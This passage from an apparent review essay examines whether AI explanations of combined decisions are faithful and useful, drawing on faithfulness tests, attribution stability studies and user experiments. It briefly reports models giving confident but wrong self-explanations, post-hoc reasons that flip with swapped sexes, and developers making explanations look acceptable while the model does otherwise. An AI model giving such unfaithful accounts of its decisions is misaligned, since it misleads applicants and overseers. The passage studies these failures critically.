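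Despite the average gains, between 6% and 15% of explanations from the ten models with published figures were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the changed case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would kill the men. The average gain was only 6.0% on such dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes cases.

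Part of the shortfall comes from models answering inconsistently, since no explanation can predict a random choice. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have produced a gain of only 77.8%. Its explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the gap.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the test with both people and language models as predictors and also found a benefit, according to Mayne and colleagues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, where explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. These explanations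 contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's answer, and the claims were often wrong. The positive results for yes-or-no judgments therefore don't show that a panel member's reasons for a long written answer are reliable.

An explanation can produce a high gain and still give the wrong reason. Someone who wrongly believes that the lender with 1,000 applicants decides by payment record would predict 96% of its decisions correctly. The test can reveal this error only if it includes enough of the 40 applicants whose income and payment record suggest different decisions.

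Mayne and colleagues took their changed cases from real data because artificial changes can produce medically impossible patients. But in real data, features that usually occur together seldom appear separately. For a loan decision, I would add artificial cases that separate the listed reason from the features that usually accompany it, provided that such applicants could exist.

A developer could test a display of component outputs by comparing predictions made from the decision alone, from the decision and the votes, and from the decision, the votes and the combination rule. As a control, the developer could substitute votes from another panel that reached the same decision. If the real votes don't improve predictions more than the control votes do, the display gives no useful information about this panel. This test doesn't measure whether people make better decisions with the display.

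### When faithfulness measures disagree

Tests of faithfulness do not always agree. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how several measures ranked explanations of models that read documents. Five agreed closely with one another and a sixth agreed moderately, but two showed no correlation with the rest.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two measures of faithfulness to language models' written explanations of their answers to commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, the measures disagreed in 48% of cases, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

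Some of this must be measurement error, but the measures also test different claims. In the earlier example, two fraud detectors flag an applicant, and either flag is enough for a refusal. Suppose the explanation lists only the first detector, and a refusal counts as a score of 1. Without the first detector, the lender still refuses her, so comprehensiveness is zero and the explanation looks worthless. With only the first detector, the lender also refuses her, so the sufficiency score is zero, which is a perfect result. Both results are correct, because the first flag was enough for a refusal but the lender would have refused her without it.

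Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreement is of this kind. A bare list of features could mean that the model's decision depends on those features, or that they are enough to support it. A list of numbers could also be a prediction of how far the score would move if each feature changed. Someone who designs a test has to choose which of these claims to test, which changed cases to compare, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues prove that reasonable choices can lead to opposite rankings of the same two explanations.

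Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among groups of features, and reports the groups with the largest shares. They show that this is equivalent to ranking notices by a particular faithfulness test, and conclude that the legal setting supports some of the choices behind that test and leaves others open. As with the comparison groups in the CFPB's commentary, choosing a different approved profile could produce different reasons.

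Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also thinks that no single measure is enough for every task. Developers should choose a measure that tests what their explanation claims. If a notice implies that the applicant would have got the loan without the late payments, the lender should test exactly that, and a good sufficiency score can't replace this test.

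Disagreement among measures makes it easier to present a weak explanation as a tested one. Developers can also make explanations look acceptable while the model does something else, which is a good reason to let outsiders test the model itself.

### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

People sometimes judge explanations by whether they stay the same when a developer retrains the model. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained hundreds of neural networks on each of several datasets, changing only the random starting values or a single training case. They used gradients to find the five most important features for each case, and measured how many of the five two networks had in common:

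| Dataset | Same person, two retrained networks | Two different people, same network |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 27% | 20% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 55% |
| Adult (income) | 83% | 46% |

These figures are for networks with different starting values. For German Credit, two networks shared on average little more than one of their top five features for the same applicant. One network's top features for two unrelated applicants overlapped almost as much. The decisions were also unstable, with at least two of 24 networks disagreeing on 57% of the German Credit test cases.

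Black and colleagues combined five to 20 networks by taking a vote among them and averaging their attributions. The attributions became more alike as the number of networks grew, and combining networks doubled agreement on key measures on average. The combined models could also abstain when the vote was too close. With ten or more networks, no two combined models gave opposite decisions on any test case, although on German Credit those with 20 networks abstained in 16.5% of cases.

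This helps applicants, who would otherwise get different reasons after every update, but it doesn't make the reasons correct. An edge detector gives the same map however often someone retrains the network. If the lender retrained models A, B and C and they learned the same rules again, averaging their explanations would again wrongly attribute a third of a refusal to late payments.

An unstable explanation can still be faithful. Two networks may use different features to reach the same decision, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. Black and colleagues also prove that two networks can make identical decisions on every case while having almost arbitrarily different gradients, except near the points where the decision changes. Each gradient would correctly describe how its network's score responds to small changes in the input, but the differences between the gradients wouldn't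 affect any decision. A gradient can therefore be both unstable and irrelevant to someone who wants to know why she was refused.

Agreement among retrained models is also weak evidence about the world. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on synthetic data in which two features played exactly symmetrical roles. For a case in which both features had the same value, the average attribution was 4.65 for one and 3.90 for the other. Four of the networks ranked the features in that order, but the fifth, whose predictions were the second most accurate, reversed it.

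Laberge and colleagues propose to report only those rankings on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. The two symmetrical features would then not be ranked against each other, but both would still rank above the other two features in the data. This caution is sensible for a scientist who wants to learn about the data. But a lender that used only one of the five models still owes the applicant that model's reasons, including any that conflict with the other four models.

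## Experiments with people who receive combined advice

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still not help the person who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers give people advice from an AI system, vary what appears next to the advice, and compare the decisions people make. An increase in correct decisions does not by itself show that people understood the system, because following a fairly reliable system more often produces the same increase.

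### Two verdicts on used cars

Mishra and colleagues recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria for the used-car study. All had bought or evaluated a used car before, and none were professional dealers. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, and three independent car experts supplied the right answers. There were four groups of 60, and all of them saw the overall advice. One group saw nothing else, the second also saw the partial verdicts from the photographs and the written data, and the third also saw an explanatory text. The fourth saw the partial verdicts and explanatory texts, with a separate text for each verdict.

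The researchers selected the listings so that the overall advice was right in exactly 75% of cases, both when the two partial verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct. The results by group were as follows:

| Display | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice alone | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
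| With partial verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| With explanatory text | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| With partial verdicts and texts | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

"Followed" here means only that the person's verdict matched the advice. Participants saw the advice from the start, so some might have reached the same verdict without it.

On average across the groups with and without texts, showing people the partial verdicts raised the share of correct advice they followed from 69.8% to 74.7%. It also lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. The net gain in correct decisions was 2.2 percentage points, which missed the preregistered significance threshold (p = 0.074).

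The texts did slightly better, raising the share of correct decisions by 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in the researchers' one-sided test (p = 0.025). People followed more of the correct advice when they had a text (74.6%, up from 69.9%), while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be chance. The researchers also tested directly whether the texts affected adherence differently for correct and wrong advice, and found no significant difference. The figures therefore suggest, but don't establish, that the texts helped people tell good advice from bad.

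### Adherence and discrimination

Two abilities are mixed together in the share of correct decisions. Adherence is following the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Discrimination is following correct advice more often than wrong advice. Write $H$ for the share of correct advice that people follow and $F$ for the share of wrong advice that they follow. One can then define

$$A = \frac{H+F}{2}, \qquad D = H - F$$

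where $A$ measures adherence and $D$ measures discrimination. If a share $p$ of the advice is correct and there are only two possible answers, the share of correct decisions is

$$pH + (1-p)(1-F) = (1-p) + (2p-1)A + \tfrac{1}{2}D$$

When advice is right 75% of the time, $2p-1$ is one half, so raising adherence by ten percentage points raises accuracy by five, even if people can't tell good advice from bad.

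In the used-car study, adherence rose from 62.0% with the plainest display to 71.0% with the fullest, and discrimination rose from 11.6 to 12.8 points. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points. By the formula, 4.5 of those points came from following the advice more often and 0.6 from better discrimination.

Someone who always followed the advice would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the best group. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A lender or car dealer who wanted only accuracy from these users could have done better by showing them only the advice and telling them to accept it.

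The benefit of the fullest display would nearly disappear with a less reliable system. If the advice were right only half the time and people responded at the same rates, they would decide correctly 55.8% of the time with the plainest display and 56.4% with the fullest. If the advice were right 40% of the time, the fullest display would lower accuracy by 1.2 points. Few people would deploy such a system, but one that is right 75% of the time overall may well be right less than half the time on some kinds of cases.

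These projections assume that people wouldn't notice the lower reliability. That seems reasonable for this study, because nobody learned the right answers along the way, but less reasonable for someone who uses a system every day.

### When the two verdicts agreed

The effect of showing the partial verdicts came almost entirely from listings on which they agreed:

| Partial verdicts | Followed correct advice, verdicts hidden | Followed correct advice, verdicts shown | Followed wrong advice, verdicts hidden | Followed wrong advice, verdicts shown |
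|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 70.8% | 80.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Disagree | 68.8% | 69.4% | 53.8% | 53.3% |

When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed the advice much more often, and the increase was larger for wrong advice than for correct advice. Seeing a disagreement changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had instead predicted that the display would help most when the verdicts conflicted, because only then would it reveal something the overall advice had hidden.

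In many real systems, agreement between components goes with accuracy, and the participants had no way to learn that it didn't in this one, so it would be unfair to call them irrational. The experiment shows that people treat agreement as a reason to follow advice without evidence that it is one. The participants may also have counted the two verdicts as independent opinions, though both came from GPT-5.1 and could share its mistakes.

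Why people ignored disagreement is less clear. They may not have known how to interpret it, since the display didn't indicate that a conflict might be a warning. The photograph verdict also tended to favour "reasonable", so a conflict may not have seemed very informative. Even people who couldn't see the partial verdicts overrode wrong advice somewhat more often on listings where the verdicts conflicted (46.2%, compared with 37.5%), which suggests that something about those cars already looked doubtful. But only eight listings of each kind had wrong advice, so this difference is weak evidence.

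The study provides limited evidence about explanations of combined decisions because the overall advice came from a separate query to GPT-5.1, which didn't use the partial verdicts on the screen as inputs. People might respond differently to the real inputs of a vote or a scorecard, although the screen could look exactly the same and most users couldn't tell the difference.

The researchers also barred the text for the overall advice from using language that revealed a conflict, so nobody could read why the advice sided with one partial verdict over the other. The study therefore tested disclosure and justification, but not an explanation of why one verdict prevailed.

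The researchers suggest several remedies for others to test, such as explaining the conflict itself, stating how reliable the system is when its verdicts conflict, or showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict. Showing them only then would at first avoid the persuasive effect of visible agreement, but regular users would soon work out that a screen without partial verdicts means the verdicts agree.

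### Panels of one, three and five trees

Each tree in a random forest makes its own prediction, so the trees can serve as a panel of real components. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from individual trees and let them combine it themselves. They recruited 348 participants through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Of these, 260 received advice from one, three or five trees, and the other 88 saw panels of three with human faces and names.

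Each person worked on 50 cases of one kind. Some predicted whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, some whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and some whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Participants gave an initial answer, read each tree's prediction with a short text about the features that most influenced it, and then gave a final answer. The researchers used only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. Participants' initial answers were right 64% of the time on average.

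Three trees helped more than one on two of the tasks. Final accuracy on income was 73.7% with three trees and 70.6% with one. On dating, median final accuracy was 68% with three trees and 64% with one. On reoffending, the number of trees made no significant difference. Five trees were not significantly better than one on any task.

People may have gained from three trees simply because they followed better advice, not because they used advice more wisely. A majority of three imperfect advisers is usually right more often than one of them. If the trees' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The true figures are probably lower because trees from one forest learn from overlapping data. The expected improvement from three trees to five makes it more striking that five brought no further benefit. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this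 to the near-even splits that a panel of five can produce. When the trees split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their initial ones on any task, and people became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks.

#### Switching to the majority

Because this experiment recorded initial answers, it can show when people actually changed their minds. The most informative cases are those in which a person's initial answer differed from the panel's majority. With only two possible answers, one of the two must be right. For panels of three, people switched to the majority's answer at these average rates:

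| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| | Split two to one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| | Split two to one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| | Split two to one | 37% | 35% |

People were much more willing to switch when the panel was unanimous, but within each row, whether the majority was right made little difference. On reoffending and dating, people switched to a wrong unanimous answer slightly more often than to a right one. These are averages of individual rates, and some participants saw few cases of a given kind, so the small differences mean little. Still, the results give no sign that reading three predictions with three texts helped people recognise a mistaken panel.

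People also switched their answers less often when one tree in a panel of five disagreed with the rest. On reoffending, they switched in 67% of cases when all five trees disagreed with them and in 38% when four did. The researchers present this as relief from pressure to conform and recommend showing minority views. But the dissent reduced switches to right answers as well as to wrong ones. When people initially disagreed with the panel about reoffending, their final answers were right 67% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 37% if one tree dissented.

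#### Why agreement and accuracy are hard to separate

The researchers controlled how many trees each person saw, but not whether the trees agreed. The trees were right more often when they were unanimous, as they would be if their errors were independent. With three independent trees that are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer would be right in about 93% of cases and a two-to-one majority in 70%.

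A person who switches more readily to a unanimous panel is therefore using a good clue. The cases also differ in difficulty, since whatever makes a case easy for three trees may make it easy for a person. On income, people's initial answers were already so accurate when the panel was unanimous that the advice didn't improve them. This experiment doesn't show that unanimity *caused* the higher accuracy, or that the extra switching was a mistake.

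The used-car study avoids this problem because its advice was equally reliable whether or not the verdicts agreed. People responded to agreement in both experiments. This often led them towards better answers about the trees, but it improved accuracy about the cars only because most of the advice was right anyway. Whether it is useful to show agreement therefore depends on how often the components are right when they agree, which readers can't see from the votes.

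Giving the panels faces, names and a conversational style changed neither accuracy nor how often people followed the majority. On the dating task, though, people rated these panels as more useful for completing the task with less effort, at 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.3 for the plain panels. So ratings of usefulness can rise even when decisions don't improve.

### Explanations with no content

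If people follow advice more often when it comes with an explanation, the cause may be the explanation's content or merely its presence. A placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but no content, helps separate these possibilities. For the used-car advice, an example is "The overall assessment takes both the photographs and the vehicle data into account." This is true of every listing, so it gives no reason for any particular verdict.

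The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, described in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). People were more willing to grant a request when it came with a reason, and a nonsensical reason worked nearly as well as a meaningful one. When granting the request had greater consequences, people paid more attention and the content of the reason mattered.

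Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used placebic explanations to check whether satisfaction surveys can detect a useful explanation. Their 189 participants, in three groups of 63, had to choose the best age for people to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best age depends on how long someone will live and, for couples, on both spouses' benefits.

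Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answers afterwards. One group received no explanation. Another received placebic ones, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The third received what the researchers call actionable explanations, for example that this person will live long and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then took a test without help:

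| Explanations during practice | Average error on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.52 years |

The group with actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group. The abstract says it significantly outperformed both other groups, but its test errors did not differ significantly from those of the group without explanations (p = 0.073). It did earn significantly higher accuracy bonuses than either group. The placebic group did no better than the group without explanations.

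Participants were about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were placebic or actionable. The researchers could confirm this statistically, but they could not confirm equivalence for satisfaction with the practice section or for how much people thought the explanations had helped them. Actionable explanations scored somewhat higher on perceived help, but not significantly. The safest conclusion is that a difference can show up on a test but not in a survey. Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with people's errors on the test.

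This experiment measured what people learned and gave them no advice to follow or reject during the test. Its design is still a good one for studying combined advice, because it compares a real explanation with a placebic one, which only looks like an explanation. Mishra and colleagues had no placebic group, so their results can't show whether people responded to the reasons in the texts or to the presence of a text.

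#### Random highlights

An older experiment shows that an empty explanation can do harm. Papenmeier and colleagues asked people to decide whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with the help of a classifier. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw the words that had most influenced the classifier, some saw words highlighted at random, and some saw no highlights. The researchers collected 286 valid responses.

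They also checked that the two kinds of highlight differed. When they gave each classifier only the four highlighted words, it repeated its original verdict at least 97% of the time for the real highlights and 72% to 77% of the time for the random ones. Guessing would have matched about half the time, so the random words contained some information, because a few words taken at random from an offensive tweet are often offensive.

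Accuracy affected people's trust more than explanations did. With the classifier that was right 76% of the time, random highlights reduced trust but real ones didn't. With the best classifier, both kinds of highlights reduced trust. People didn't trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong, even when they saw real highlights. This is encouraging, but most people can see for themselves whether a tweet is offensive, while an applicant or a doctor often can't check a combined decision so easily.

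An experiment therefore needs a group that gets no explanation as well as one that gets a placebic explanation. If a real explanation beats only random highlights, the random highlights may have made people suspicious.

### False trust in answers people cannot check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave secondary-school graduates difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 that they couldn't easily check. Each participant judged eight answers, four of which were right, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 participants.

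One group saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, or an explanation that another model wrote afterwards to defend the answer. The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer. The researchers define false trust as the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | False trust |
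|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

These figures don't support the abstract's claim that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates, the measure of discrimination used above, was larger with every kind of explanation than with none. It was as large for full reasoning traces as for two-sided explanations, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation.

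The two-sided explanation does have one apparent advantage. People who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw no explanation, whereas the argument for the answer led people to accept more. This could matter a great deal when a wrong answer is dangerous, but the difference may not appear in a larger study. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on each rate is roughly ten percentage points, and the main text reports no significance tests.

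The used-car results are also a reason for caution. When the partial verdicts conflicted, people with the fullest display could read an argument for each side, but showing them the verdicts brought no detectable benefit. Reading the case against a specific answer may help more than reading two assessments that don't address each other.

False trust depends on how often the system is right, so it is easy to misread. With the acceptance rates for the argument in favour of the answer, false trust is 44% if half of all answers are right, but it would be 8% if nine in ten were right, even though people would be no better at spotting mistakes. In the used-car study, false trust was 21.7% with both the plainest and the fullest display, about half the figures here, mainly because more of the advice was correct. Researchers should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately and not compare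 false trust between systems of different accuracy.

Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the arguments in favour of the answer, but for only 56.5% of the full reasoning traces. The arguments were written afterwards by a different model that had no part in producing the answer. The traces came from the run that produced the answer, although they may not describe faithfully how the model reached it. On this question, participants preferred the most plausible account to the one most closely connected to the decision.

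### A design to separate useful from superficial explanations

None of these experiments compared a correct explanation of how a combined decision followed from its components with a convincing imitation. A better experiment could use a system simple enough for researchers to know the correct explanation. For example, three small models could vote on whether a borrower will default, with the majority deciding. Participants would see the details of past loans and predict whether the borrowers defaulted. The cases must be loans that a lender granted, so that researchers know the outcomes.

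Researchers would assign participants at random to one of seven groups:

| What participants see | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The loan details only | How well people do without advice |
| The combined decision | The effect of the advice itself |
| The decision and a placebic text | The effect of having any text |
| The decision and the three votes | The effect of showing the components |
| The decision and votes from a different borrower with the same decision | Whether the votes have to be the real ones |
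| The decision, the votes, the voting rule and what would have reversed the decision | The effect of explaining the combined decision |
| The decision and how often the system is right with this split of votes | The effect of a reliability figure without reasons |

The placebic text should match the real explanation in length, layout and tone. The borrowed votes serve as the same kind of control for a display of components, since they look genuine but give no information about this borrower beyond the decision. Experimenters would have to tell participants afterwards that some displays weren't genuine.

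In every group, half the participants would get a system that is right more often when its models agree, as with the trees. The other half would get a system whose accuracy is unrelated to agreement, as with the cars. A practice round that reveals the correct answers would let people learn which kind of system they have. A useful display of votes should then help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice when agreement is informative, and it shouldn't make them follow the advice more often when agreement is uninformative. If people follow unanimous votes equally often with both systems, they are responding to agreement regardless of whether it is informative.

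Participants should give an initial answer before they see the advice, so that researchers can tell whether the advice changed their minds or they already agreed with it. The experiment also needs many cases in which the combined decision is wrong. Each participant in the used-car study saw only four. With 40 cases, and a wrong decision in half of them, each person's discrimination score would be much less noisy. If these scores had a standard deviation of 18 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups would take about 200 people in each. Participants should know that the sample contains more errors than usual. Researchers can use the formula above to calculate what the same response rates would mean for a more reliable system.

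The main outcomes would be adherence and discrimination. Accuracy would be compared with both unaided judgment and a policy of always following the advice. The survey should also include satisfaction, mainly to see whether people rate the real explanation higher than the placebic one.

Deciding whether to follow advice is only one use of an explanation, so the experiment should include others. In some cases, researchers could make one model misread a borrower's income as zero, then ask participants whether anything had gone wrong and where. In others, participants could choose which change to an application would have reversed the decision, which is closer to what a refused applicant needs to know before contesting it or applying again. Asking participants to predict the system's decisions on changed cases would show whether they had understood how it decides.

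Different displays would probably work best for different tasks. Showing the votes may be the best way to find a faulty model, and stating what would have reversed the decision should help most with choosing what to change. The reliability figure, which doesn't explain the decision at all, might well be the best display for deciding whether to follow the advice.
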